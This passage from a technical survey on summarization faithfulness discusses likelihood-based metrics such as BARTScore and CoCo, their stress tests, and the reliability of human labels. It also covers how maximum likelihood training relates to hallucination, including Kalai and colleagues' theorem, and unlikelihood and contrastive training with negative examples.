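averaged over all tokens and multiplied by 7. A token with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$ has a penalty of 0.06 before the multiplication. If $p$ is only 0.1, so that reading the article made the token less likely, the penalty is 1.26. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, this score agreed with human ratings better than plain BARTScore in most comparisons. On XSum summaries from FRANK, a collection of labelled factual errors, its rank correlation was only 0.141, and a method that compares word vectors did slightly better.

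Son and colleagues obtain $q$ by giving the summarizer an empty article. Xie and colleagues had rejected this method because it can make a summarizer give nearly every word a probability close to zero. Son and colleagues found that this problem hardly affected their penalty, which had a correlation of 0.997 with a version that used a separate language model for $q$.

CoCo's subtraction doesn't remove the advantage of copied text. *The Exploration of Knowledge-Preserving Prompts for Document Summarisation* (2023) compares ordinary machine summaries with ones guided by facts from the human summary. CoCo scored the ordinary summaries higher, although the guided ones were often more consistent with the article. The paper attributes this to ordinary summaries reusing the article's exact words. The problem was worse on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum.

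### Stress tests

The same weakness appears in an extreme form when someone submits the whole article as its own summary. He and colleagues found that the article gets a BARTScore of −0.37, compared with an average of −1.38 for human summaries. Without dividing by length, the article scores −166 and the human summary −83, which puts them in the right order but would also reward summaries that are far too short. An exact copy of the article is faithful, but the test shows that BARTScore doesn't measure summary quality in general, even though people use it for that.

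Repetition raises a summary's score only when there is a lot of it. Adding ten copies of the summary's last four words lowered the score to −1.49, but adding thirty copies raised it to −1.09.

He and colleagues also trained two sizes of BART and two of T5 on CNN/DailyMail, then used each model to score the summaries from all four. Each model gave its own summaries the highest average score. For example, BART-large scored its own at −0.278 and T5-small's at −0.390, while T5-small scored its own at −0.227 and BART-large's at −0.397. Ranking summarizers by BARTScore therefore partly measures how similar they are to BART.

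BARTScore did better on factual errors. He et al. swapped names, nouns and verbs between sentences, negated sentences and replaced some with irrelevant ones. They list none of these changes among BARTScore's failures when it uses the article. However, BARTScore passes their test if its average score over 100 summaries falls, which can happen even if many of the altered summaries score higher than the originals.

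A robust score should also stay about the same when the wording changes and the meaning doesn't. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* includes BARTScore among the six tools it tests, so it comes close to the paraphrase control for a summarizer's probabilities, though it doesn't pair the paraphrases with unfaithful edits. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways, such as replacing words with synonyms, simplifying sentences or turning a statement into an equivalent negation. The documents were too long for most of the tools, so the researchers scored each summary sentence against the most similar passages and kept the highest score.

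On summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments, BARTScore fell after nearly every kind of rewrite. It was fairly stable on science fiction stories and computer science papers, but the scale may explain this difference. The researchers converted the average log-likelihood per token back into a probability, which was about 0.16 for the legal summaries and 0.03 for the other two domains. If the average log-likelihood falls by 0.2, the probability drops by 0.029 for the legal summaries and by only 0.005 for the others. BARTScore may therefore have been equally sensitive to wording in all three domains. The study has no human labels, and only an automatic check confirmed that the rewrites kept the meaning.

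### Why the same score succeeds and fails

Part of the disagreement between these results and the contrastive failures comes from different standards for a good result. BARTScore's 83.6% on the sentence pairs looks impressive because people did no better and earlier tools reached about 70%. In FacEval, BART-large scored the correct chat summary higher in 86.9% of comparisons, which looks like a failure because it was wrong 13% of the time. The 2019 test also counted how often the gold summary scored higher than all its rivals, which is much harder than scoring higher than one.

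But the difference between 84% here and 32% in FIB, where BLOOM scored the XSum pairs by the same formula, is too large to be explained by that alone. It probably depends most on who or what wrote the two texts. In the experiments of He and colleagues, BART-large gave T5's summaries a log-probability of about −0.39 per token, while BARTScore, which also uses a BART-large, gave human summaries −1.38. The comparison is rough because the two networks were trained separately, but it suggests that machine text has an advantage of about 1 per token, easily enough to outweigh the effect of a wrong name. In the pairs from Falke and colleagues, FAS generated both sentences, so neither has this advantage.

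The agreement also depends on the kind of error. FAS makes many of its mistakes by jumping from one copied fragment to another, and a network that gives continued copying a high probability gives the jump a low one. Most errors in XSum summaries are additions, which don't interrupt a copied fragment.

Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021), in *Estimation of Summary-to-Text Inconsistency by Mismatched Embeddings*, tested the same tools on machine and human text. For each word in a summary, their own tool, ESTIME, finds the place in the article with the most similar context, then counts how often the word there is different. It doesn't use a summarizer's probabilities. On machine summaries from 16 systems, ESTIME's rank correlation with expert ratings of consistency was about 0.37, the best of all the tools. They then took 2,000 human summaries and replaced three words in each with a language model's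 most probable alternatives. The best correlation between any tool's scores and the presence of these errors was 0.17. Judging by another coefficient they report, a random clean summary scored better than a random altered one about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

Vasilyev and Bohannon point out that machine summaries often copy long passages, so mismatches are easy to find, while people vary their wording more. Some of the replacements may also have been harmless synonyms, which would make the result look worse than it is. Still, a tool that agrees with human labels on machine summaries can miss most of the small errors in human-written ones.

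### How reliable are the human labels?

All these correlations depend on the human judgements being correct. Falke and colleagues checked this by comparing crowdworkers' labels with those of two annotators from their own laboratory on 140 sentences. With nine workers per sentence, agreement reached a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Falke and colleagues had each sentence labelled separately and counted a summary as incorrect if any of its sentences was incorrect.

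Many datasets have only one label per summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators accept a summary when most of it is right. They had five language models judge each sentence separately, then combined the verdicts by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum applies the strict rule that one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. The mean gives partial credit, for example 0.67 if two of three sentences are faithful. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the mean for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

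The minimum is at a disadvantage in this comparison because a single false alarm by the model changes it completely. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked 492 sentences by hand. The models disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 29% of sentences, which the team calculated was too few to explain the result.

They then looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models rejected the same sentence or sentences. An annotator reviewed 78 of the rejected sentences and found 61 of them unfaithful. Such summaries made up 2% of those labelled faithful in the CNN/DailyMail part of AggreFact, a collection of earlier human labels, but 40% in the rest. So the labels seem fairly good on CNN/DailyMail, where probability does best, and BARTScore's results there probably don't depend on careless annotators.

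Averaging could still make BARTScore look better than it is, because the score is an average over tokens. If one wrong name lowers the log-likelihood of a 60-token summary by 6, it lowers the score by just 0.1. An annotator who overlooks the same error will agree with the score, and this agreement will count towards the correlation. Most XSum summaries are one sentence long, so averaging across sentences can't explain the weak results there. Zhang and colleagues did find a similar tendency within sentences, using other datasets.

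### High loss and high uncertainty

Human-written references also contain errors, and if those errors made the references less probable, bad training data could be removed automatically. During training, the loss of a reference is its negative log-likelihood, usually averaged over tokens. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) proposed dropping the examples with the highest loss. According to Song and colleagues, the method is based on the observation that references with unsupported content have a higher loss than others.

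Flores and Cohan found in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) that unfaithful reference summaries have higher loss than faithful ones on some datasets but not others. Where they don't, dropping high-loss examples does little to reduce invented names. Loss on named entities was a better sign of an error than loss on the whole summary. This makes sense because an unsupported name may be only two tokens out of twenty, and a faithful reference with unusual wording can have a higher average loss.

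Song and colleagues split XSum's training examples by two losses on the reference summary, one from BART with the article and one from GPT-2 without it. Subtracting BART's loss from GPT-2's gives a form of pointwise mutual information. Training on examples where this difference was large produced more faithful summaries than training on examples where it was small. After training on examples with a low GPT-2 loss, BART wrote that "hundreds of people" were taking part in a lightsaber class that had six pupils. A low loss can therefore mean that a reference is generic rather than faithful.

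Unsupported content is also linked to the model's uncertainty while it writes. Researchers measure this by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid y_{<t}, x) \log p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

When Song and colleagues replaced the article with an unrelated one, average entropy rose from about 2 to more than 4 for summaries that mostly copy, but only from about 3.6 to 4.2 for abstractive summaries. High entropy can thus indicate that the article doesn't support the summary, but it is also normal when there are many good ways to continue. In one case, a summary quoting a boss who wanted "a lot of money" was paired with an article about bee-eaters, and BART's five most probable words in the position of "money" included "honey".

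Van der Poel and colleagues found that models are more likely to give high probability to unsupported tokens when entropy is high. Their explanation is that an uncertain model falls back on text that is common in general. They therefore use PMI only at uncertain steps. At each step, the program scores a candidate token $v$ by

$$\log p(v \mid y_{<t}, x) - \lambda \, \mathbb{1}[H_t \ge \tau] \, \log p(v \mid y_{<t})$$

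The bracket equals 1 if entropy is at least the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose two candidates have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25 with the article, and 0.60 and 0.10 without it. Ordinary scoring favors the first. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and entropy above the threshold, the scores are −0.95 and −0.24, so the second ranks higher because the article raised its probability and lowered the first's.

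On XSum, the correction lowered the probability of unsupported tokens while ROUGE and BERTScore stayed close to those of standard methods. It can't help with errors the model makes confidently, because entropy is then low and the method uses the ordinary log-likelihood.

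## What maximum likelihood training does and does not promise

Maximum likelihood training raises the probability of human-written reference summaries. It never labels any text as false, so it lowers the probability of unfaithful summaries only indirectly. The training objective largely explains how weak this effect is and when it fails to occur.

### What the loss rewards

Suppose that many journalists each wrote a summary of the same document $x$. Let $p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of their summaries and $p(y \mid x)$ the model's distribution, as before. Training minimizes the average negative log-likelihood of the human summaries:

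$$L = -\sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x)$$

Adding and subtracting $\log p_{\text{data}}$ splits this loss into two parts:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x) \log p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}_{\text{entropy of the data}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x) \log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}}_{\text{divergence of the model from the data}}$$

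The entropy measures how much the human summaries vary, and training can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's distribution is the same as that of the human summaries. A perfectly trained model therefore reproduces the distribution of the human summaries, including any unfaithful ones.

If no journalist would ever write a certain summary, its $p_{\text{data}}$ is zero, so its term in the sum is zero whatever probability the model gives it. Giving it probability raises the loss only by leaving less for the summaries that people do write, since all probabilities add up to one.

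The penalty for giving some probability to false summaries is small. Suppose a model gives 5% of its probability to false summaries that no one would write and divides the other 95% exactly as the journalists do. The divergence is $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$, or about 0.002 per token for a 25-token summary. The penalty is larger for giving too little probability to good summaries. If people wrote a certain group of summaries 5% of the time and the model gave that group a probability of only 0.005%, the divergence would be about 0.30. The loss thus favors covering everything people might write, even if some probability goes to text they would not.

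A single training step also adjusts tokens' scores without regard to their meaning. The network computes a raw score for every token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The step raises the reference token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose the reference is "He likes military" and the network gives "likes" a probability of 0.6, "loves" 0.2 and "hates" 0.2. The step lowers the scores of "loves" and "hates" by the same amount, although only "hates" reverses the meaning. The network can still learn the difference from other examples, because references for similar chats will contain "loves" more often than "hates".

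### Good ranking and faithful writing

Even a perfectly trained model can fail every contrastive test. Suppose that 95% of the human summaries of a document are faithful and spread evenly over 1,000 different texts, while the other 5% are unfaithful and spread evenly over 10. A model that matches this distribution gives each faithful summary a probability of 0.095% and each unfaithful one 0.5%, so every unfaithful summary is about five times as probable as any faithful gold summary. Yet 95% of the summaries sampled from the model are faithful.

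In general, if a share $\epsilon$ of the probability is spread evenly over $m$ unfaithful texts and the rest over $n$ faithful ones, each unfaithful text is more probable than each faithful one when

$$\frac{n}{m} > \frac{1 - \epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

With 5% unfaithful text, this requires more than 19 faithful wordings for each unfaithful one. With 1%, it requires more than 99.

A model can also give the gold summary a higher probability than any unfaithful one and still produce mostly unfaithful summaries when sampled. Suppose the gold summary has a weight of 1 and each of 50 unfaithful variants has a weight of 0.05. The gold summary is 20 times as probable as any single variant, but the variants together have 2.5 of the total weight of 3.5, so about 71% of summaries sampled from these 51 texts are unfaithful.

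The result also depends on how the program picks its summary. Many programs sample at a lower "temperature", which makes probable texts even more probable. A temperature of 0.5, applied here to whole summaries, squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one.

| | 1,000 faithful texts, 10 unfaithful | One gold text, 50 unfaithful variants |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which gold scores higher | 0% | 100% |
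| Unfaithful share when sampling | 5% | 71% |
| Unfaithful share at temperature 0.5 | 22% | 11% |
| Most probable text | Unfaithful | Faithful |

Ranking the gold summary above unfaithful ones is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful sampling. The ranking matters more for a program that finds the single most probable summary. If the gold summary were more probable than every possible unfaithful text, the most probable summary would be faithful, but a contrastive test compares the gold summary with only a few of those texts.

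### Unfaithful references

If every reference summary in the training data were faithful and the model fit their distribution perfectly, it would give unfaithful summaries zero probability. So when a model gives an unfaithful summary a higher probability than a faithful human-written one, the cause must be unfaithful references, an imperfect fit, or both.

The share of unfaithful references in XSum is far above the 5% in the example. Of the 500 references that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, 73.1% contained additions (extrinsic errors) and 7.4% contained distortions (intrinsic errors). In *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, King, Shen and colleagues (2022) counted unsupported words instead. The article did not support 17.78% of the words in XSum references, compared with 1.57% in CNN/DailyMail, though they checked only twenty examples from each dataset.

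The summarizers that Maynez and colleagues tested made additions in 63% to 72% of their summaries, about as often as the journalists did. The journalists presumably knew the facts they added. But even for the best system, annotators agreed that the content was true in only about one in ten of its unfaithful summaries. The systems had learned from the references that summaries usually contain such details, but they rarely supplied the right ones.

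*FEQA* (2020) found that systems trained on CNN/DailyMail wrote much more faithful sentences than those trained on XSum, two of which made faithfulness errors in more than half of their sentences. This fits the explanation that bad references cause errors, but XSum also requires more rewording, which gives systems more chances to make mistakes. Song and colleagues' experiment, which trained BART on different parts of XSum, is better evidence that the references matter because it used only one dataset.

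### Limited data and networks

Noise in the references can't explain all the errors. The four systems that Maynez and colleagues tested made intrinsic errors in 17% to 20% of their summaries, more than twice the rate in the references. Some of the distortions in the journalists' references were also harmless, such as writing "President Obama" when the article mentions Obama and the office but never connects them.

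Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) write in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* that such errors often mix up two facts. From "Jenny likes dancing. Bob likes playing football", a system might produce "Jenny likes playing football". All the words are in the source, so avoiding the error requires keeping track of who likes what.

Maynez and colleagues also compared two networks of the same general design, using the same XSum references for both. One started from random values and wrote faithful summaries for 20.7% of the articles. The other started from BERT, a network already trained on a large amount of text, and wrote faithful summaries for 26.9%. Since the references were the same, this modest improvement must come from the starting point. The second network still made intrinsic errors in 16.9% of its summaries.

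The loss formula also doesn't show how few reference summaries the training data contain for each article. XSum has about 204,000 training articles but only one reference for each, so no network is trained on the full range of good summaries for any article. The network has to generalize from other articles, and it can do so badly even if every reference is faithful.

### Filling in the usual details

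King and colleagues analyze how likelihood training leads a model to guess wrongly when the article lacks information. One XSum reference says that the football club Cheltenham Town had signed "Hibernian striker Brian Graham on a free transfer". The article doesn't give his first name or position, or mention that the transfer was free. BART's summary called him "midfielder Scott Graham" and said he had joined on loan until the end of the season.

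Of 43 XSum references about player signings, all gave the player's full name, 88% the position and 78% the contract length. A network can therefore reach a high likelihood on such references only if it gives a high probability to including these details, even when the article lacks them. King and colleagues assume that the more probable a detail is, the more probable the best summary containing it is. Under this assumption, the most probable summary includes a detail whenever its most probable value is more probable than leaving the detail out.

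Suppose a model gives "midfielder" 35%, "defender" 25%, "striker" 20%, "goalkeeper" 8%, and no position at all 12% (only the last figure is based on the data). The most probable summary calls the player a midfielder, even though the model's own probabilities imply that this is correct in only 40% of the cases where a summary names a position. Under the same assumption, the best summary that says "midfielder" would also score higher than the best one without a position in a contrastive test. The loan in the example is a different kind of error, because it contradicts the article, which states that Graham signed a two-year contract.

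King and colleagues found that BART named the most common player positions even more often than the references did. Its summaries also overused common word sequences in general, as their analysis predicts. These results do not show that the network learned the wrong probabilities. If 35% of players were midfielders and an article gave no clue, a program that always chose the most probable position would write "midfielder" every time, even if its probabilities were perfect.

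King and colleagues showed the guessing more directly in a small experiment. They wrote a three-sentence article about a fatal fire and made nine versions by varying the type of building and the made-up location. BART's summary gave a wrong location in all nine cases, and in eight it mentioned arrests or people in the hospital, neither of which was in the article. News reports about fires often contain such details. BART also learned to generate text that isn't a summary. "All pictures are copyrighted" appears as a reference 44 times in XSum's training and validation data, and BART generated it for four test articles.

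### Blocking the guesses

King and colleagues changed the search but not the probabilities, to test whether the same network could produce better summaries. Their program, PINOCCHIO, adds a check to beam search. It accepts a token if at least one of eight rules suggests it is safe. For example, the network may predict it with high confidence, it may appear in the part of the article the network is drawing on, or it may be a common word. If none of the top candidates passes, the program removes the last token and tries another path. After too many such steps, it stops without producing a summary.

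Human annotators rated the results for XSum and for SCD, a dataset that King and colleagues built for describing scientific concepts from research papers. (The counts follow from the reported percentages.)

| | BART | BART with PINOCCHIO |
|---|---|---|
| XSum: summaries written | 282 | 211 |
| XSum: fully faithful | 81 (28.7%) | 89 (42.2%) |
| SCD: summaries written | 268 | 207 |
| SCD: fully faithful | 56 (20.9%) | 82 (39.6%) |

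On XSum, the share of faithful summaries rose mostly because PINOCCHIO produced no summary for 71 articles. It wrote only eight more fully faithful summaries than BART. On SCD it wrote 26 more, so BART's probabilities did allow better summaries that ordinary beam search had missed. On CNN/DailyMail, where the articles mostly support the reference summaries, PINOCCHIO almost never backtracked.

These results support the idea that BART guesses details the article doesn't settle. They don't prove that unfaithful references cause the guessing, since King and colleagues didn't retrain BART on faithful ones. PINOCCHIO also relied on a rule written for XSum, which replaces an unsupported first name with "Mr" or "Ms". King and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting about twenty examples per dataset, and the settings did not transfer well to PEGASUS.

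Summaries became slightly less fluent, and their ROUGE-1 score on the same XSum articles fell from 0.442 to 0.431. ROUGE rewards guessing somewhat, because a guessed detail can match the reference by luck, and even a wrong one often comes with the usual phrasing.

### From judging text to writing it

King and colleagues conjecture that likelihood training on unsupported reference summaries guarantees errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that errors can be unavoidable even when the training data contain none. They published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

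Their theorem connects writing valid text with recognizing it. For each prompt $x$, which here would be a document, there is a set $V_x$ of valid responses and a set $E_x$ of plausible but wrong ones. Let $K$ be the smallest number of wrong responses for any prompt. One can turn the model into a classifier by calling a response valid if its probability is above $1/K$. The classifier's test consists half of real training examples and half of wrong responses drawn at random, each with equal probability. If $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is its error rate on this test, the share of errors in the model's own output is at least

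$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} \;-\; \frac{\max_x |V_x|}{\min_x |E_x|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training text that does.

The proof treats the classifier's two possible mistakes separately. One is accepting a wrong response because its probability is above the cut-off. The model writes such a response with probability greater than $1/K$, while the response's weight in the test is at most $1/(2K)$, so the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

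The other possible mistake is a valid response below the cut-off. Suppose 30% of the training text is there. If $\delta$ is zero, 30% of the model's output is too. Each valid response below the cut-off has a probability of at most $1/K$, so a handful of them can account for only a little of that 30%, and wrong responses must account for the rest. The valid training texts below the cut-off make up 15% of the test, which again gives the factor of two.

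Kalai and colleagues also explain why $\delta$ should be small after maximum likelihood training. If it weren't, raising or lowering all the probabilities above the cut-off by a common factor would reduce the loss. A network flexible enough to make this adjustment would have learned to do so during training.

The theorem works best for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is only about 0.5%. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model with a small $\delta$ should give a wrong date at least about 20% of the time, minus a term that depends on the number of training examples. That term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion.

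### What this means for summaries

The theorem allows prompts, so one can treat the document as the prompt and unfaithful summaries as the errors. But it requires error-free training data, which XSum does not provide. Kalai and colleagues expect noisy data to produce even more errors, but they don't prove a bound for that case.

The middle term is also a problem for summarization, because a document has a huge number of faithful summaries, whereas a birthday has only one correct date. The term divides the largest number of valid responses for any document by the smallest number of plausible errors for any document. If a long report has more faithful summaries than a short news item has plausible unfaithful ones, the ratio exceeds one, and the bound falls to zero or below and does not constrain the error rate.

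Failures in contrastive tests can't replace $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ either. The classifier applies one cut-off to all documents and is tested on randomly chosen errors, so a model might rank every pair for the same document correctly and still classify badly.

Good classification does not guarantee faithful writing either. Suppose the gold summary is the only training data for its document, and the model gives it a probability of 29% and each of its 50 unfaithful variants 1.4%. With a cut-off of 2%, the classifier makes no mistakes, yet 71% of the output is unfaithful. This is consistent with the theorem because $\delta$ is large, at 71%. Further training would reduce $\delta$, and if $\delta$ reached zero while the classifier remained perfect, the unfaithful output would disappear.

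The result about rare facts is relevant mainly to facts that a summary adds to what the document says, such as a footballer's first name. A faithful summary needs only facts that are in the document, so the network doesn't need to have memorized them in training.

Few published objections seem to target the theorem directly, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They count a long response as an error whether it contains one false statement or ten, although it would be natural to distinguish degrees. They also stress that the bound makes errors unavoidable only for base models, which have had no training beyond the initial fit to text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same point, noting that models can abstain when uncertain. A summarizer can do this by leaving out a doubtful detail.

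Earlier work in this line defined error differently. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that any model that gives every text some probability will sometimes write a false one, so the interesting question is how often. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, that framework has no prompts. A model trained on Wikipedia errs in this sense when it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. But a summary can repeat a statement from the training data and still be unfaithful to its document.

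Other theoretical results are more encouraging because they concern a less demanding task. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) builds on a model in which an algorithm sees more and more examples from an unknown language and must produce new valid strings. If the possible languages can be listed one after another, some algorithm makes only a finite number of errors. This doesn't contradict Kalai and colleagues, because the algorithm doesn't have to match the probabilities of the examples. In the original version of the model, it could even end up producing a vanishingly small part of the language. A summarizer could likewise avoid most errors by always copying the article's first sentence, but it would have a very high loss on XSum.

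## Training summarizers on wrong examples

Likelihood training penalizes unfaithful summaries only indirectly, so researchers have tried adding summaries marked as wrong to the training data. They have done this in several ways since 2019, and most report somewhat more faithful output. Very few checked whether the trained model gives a correct text a higher probability than a wrong one, and the clearest check tested chatbots rather than summarizers.

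### Lowering the probability of wrong words

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for giving probability to tokens the model should avoid. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, designed it to stop language models from repeating themselves, but the unwanted token can just as well be a factual error. If $c$ is the wrong word at position $t$, the loss there is

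$$L_t = -\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \;-\; \alpha \log\big(1 - p(c \mid y_{<t}, x)\big)$$

The first term is the usual likelihood loss. The second directly penalizes the probability the model gives to the wrong word. This penalty is zero when that probability is zero and grows without limit as it approaches one. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Take the reference "He likes military" again, with the same probabilities as before. A program has swapped in "hates", which becomes the negative token, and $\alpha$ is 1. Let $q$ be the probability of the negative token, here 0.2. One training step lowers its raw score by $(1+\alpha)q$, which is 0.4. It lowers the score of any other word with probability $p$ by $p\,(1 - \alpha q/(1-q))$, except that the reference word also gets a bonus of 1. With a step size of 1, far larger than in real training, the result is:

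| Word | Before | Score change, likelihood only | After | Score change with unlikelihood | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| likes | 0.60 | +0.40 | 0.73 | +0.55 | 0.77 |
| loves | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.13 | −0.15 | 0.13 |
| hates | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.13 | −0.40 | 0.10 |

Unlikelihood training separates "hates" from "loves", which likelihood training alone does not. It also widens the gap in log-probability between "likes" and "hates" from 1.10 to 2.05, compared with 1.70 after likelihood training alone. Welleck and colleagues point out that when the model is badly wrong, giving the negative token more than half of the probability, a step with $\alpha = 1$ has the side effect of raising the scores of all other tokens, including ones that nobody has marked as right.

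Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, used the method against contradictions in chatbots and ran a contrastive test before and after. Each pair had one reply that was consistent with an earlier statement and one that contradicted it. The score was perplexity, which ranks texts in the same order as length-normalized log-likelihood. The table shows how often the consistent reply won:

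| Consistent reply | Likelihood only | With unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the statement, same conversation | 72% | 96% |
| Follows from the statement, according to fact labels only | 41% | 85% |
| Neutral | 18% | 78% |

One speaker had said that they did not like running. Before the extra training, the model gave "I love running" a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9, so the contradiction was more probable. Afterwards, the perplexities were 226.9 and 9.4. Perplexity on ordinary conversations rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

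So training on wrong examples can change the ranking a great deal. But the test contradictions came from the same dataset as the 110,000 the model had learned to avoid, so the results don't show how it would handle other errors. The gains were also smaller when the context was a whole conversation, where the win rate for neutral replies rose from 36.8% to 69.8%.

### Separating right and wrong summaries inside the network

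Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, used contrastive training, which works on the network's internal representations. They run correct and wrong summaries of an article through the summarizer, average the vectors that its last layer produces for the tokens, and pass the average through a small extra network. The resulting vector represents the whole summary. Let $s_{ik}$ be the cosine similarity between the vectors of summaries $i$ and $k$, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Each pair of correct summaries $i$ and $j$ adds this term to the loss:

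$$\ell_{ij} = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

The sum in the denominator covers all the other summaries, correct and wrong, and $\tau$ is a constant that Cao and Wang set to 1. The loss is the total of these terms divided by the number of pairs. The correct summaries are the reference and a version of it translated into German and back. Suppose these two have a similarity of 0.9, and a single wrong summary has a similarity of 0.8 to the reference. The fraction for the reference is then 0.52, and its term in the loss is 0.64. If training reduces the wrong summary's similarity to 0, the term falls to 0.34.

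This formula contains no token probabilities, so the loss can change the ranking only indirectly, by changing layers that also produce those probabilities. Cao and Wang add this loss to the ordinary likelihood loss with equal weight.

They made the wrong summaries in four ways, which they illustrate with a reference about a short-eared owl found emaciated in Flintshire:

| Method | What the program does | Result |
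|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Replaces a name with another of the same type from the article | The owl was in Bettisfield |
| Mask and fill | Hides a name or a related phrase and has BART fill the gap without the article | The owl was dead in London |
| Regeneration | Keeps the text before a name and has a summarizer write the rest | The owl was in Nottinghamshire |
| Low-confidence output | Takes a summarizer's own summary if the first token of a name or number had a low probability | A golden owl was in Lancashire |

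The last method relies on a pattern in 600 summaries that Cao and Wang had annotated, where BART tended to give wrong details a low probability. For example, it gave the first token of a wrong "Manchester City" a probability of 0.10, but gave 0.92 to "Wayne", Rooney's correct first name, which wasn't in the article either. Cao and Wang chose the probability cut-off from these annotations and didn't check every summary below it, so some of the "wrong" examples may be faithful. The method also selects errors with a low probability, while the errors that score above human-written summaries in contrastive tests are the ones with a high probability.

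For the human evaluation, three annotators compared summaries of 100 articles from each dataset with those of a BART trained by likelihood alone. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won and lost, and the rest were ties:

| Training | XSum, factual | XSum, informative | CNN/DM, factual | CNN/DM, informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood, mask and fill | 26.3 / 11.7 | 6.3 / 13.0 | 17.3 / 3.0 | 18.0 / 11.0 |
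| CLIFF, low-confidence output | 31.3 / 7.0 | 8.7 / 13.0 | 20.0 / 2.3 | 15.7 / 8.7 |
| CLIFF, summaries of other articles | 21.7 / 10.3 | 5.3 / 14.7 | 20.7 / 2.3 | 17.3 / 8.0 |

All three kinds of training made the summaries more factual. On XSum they also made them slightly less informative, although Cao and Wang describe the low-confidence version as better on both counts. The negatives in the last row are summaries of other articles in the same training batch, with no deliberate errors. Surprisingly, they worked as well on CNN/DailyMail as the negatives designed to resemble real mistakes. At least part of the benefit there may come from making the model rely more on the article in general.

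Cao and Wang's automatic evaluation compares CLIFF fairly with unlikelihood training because both used the same negatives, whereas in the human evaluation they used different ones. QuestEval compares a summary with its article using questions about both, and CLIFF scored higher on it in 12 of 14 comparisons on BART and 11 of 14 on PEGASUS. The differences were mostly small. On XSum, BART scored 33.09 with likelihood training alone and 33.35 with CLIFF's low-confidence negatives.

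Training against one kind of error can also make summaries worse. Cao and Wang tried negative examples made by the same rules as the training data for the fact checker FactCC. Unlikelihood training on them lowered BART's FactCC score on CNN/DailyMail from 49.07 to 35.09, whereas CLIFF left it almost unchanged at 49.62. With low-confidence negatives, unlikelihood training also lowered the ROUGE-L score on XSum from 37.14 to 32.04. Without the small extra network, CLIFF's summaries contained more nonsense and repetition.

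CLIFF gives some evidence that gains carry over to unfamiliar errors. Entity swaps imitate only intrinsic errors, while most of BART's errors on XSum were extrinsic. Training CLIFF on swaps still raised the XSum QuestEval score to 33.30. But Cao and Wang evaluated only the summaries the models wrote, not whether the models gave the gold summary a higher probability than a wrong one.

### What happens to the probabilities

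Song and colleagues came closer to such a test when they compared the three objectives on BART. They repeated their comparison of right and random articles with each trained model. The average probabilities of the nouns, verbs, names and numbers in human summaries, for the models trained on CNN/DailyMail, are:

| Training | Mostly copied, right article | Mostly copied, random article | Abstractive, right article | Abstractive, random article |
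|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.775 | 0.085 | 0.222 | 0.058 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.339 | 0.016 | 0.101 | 0.017 |
| Contrastive | 0.762 | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.046 |

Unlikelihood training more than halved the probability of words in correct summaries, probably because this version penalizes every token of a wrong summary, including the many it shares with the reference. If a token gets an equal reward and penalty in the same context, its loss is $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. Training then lowers the probability of any such token that starts above 0.5, even if the token is correct.

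A ranking depends only on relative probabilities, so a lower probability isn't a failure in itself. For mostly copied summaries, the average probability with the right article was about 9 times the average with a random one under likelihood training, 21 times under unlikelihood training and 11 times under contrastive training. Unlikelihood training separates the two cases best by this measure, but a summary of a completely different article is far easier to reject than one with a single wrong name. The two methods also used different negative examples, mask-and-fill summaries for unlikelihood training and low-confidence output for contrastive training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

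### Ranking a model's own summaries

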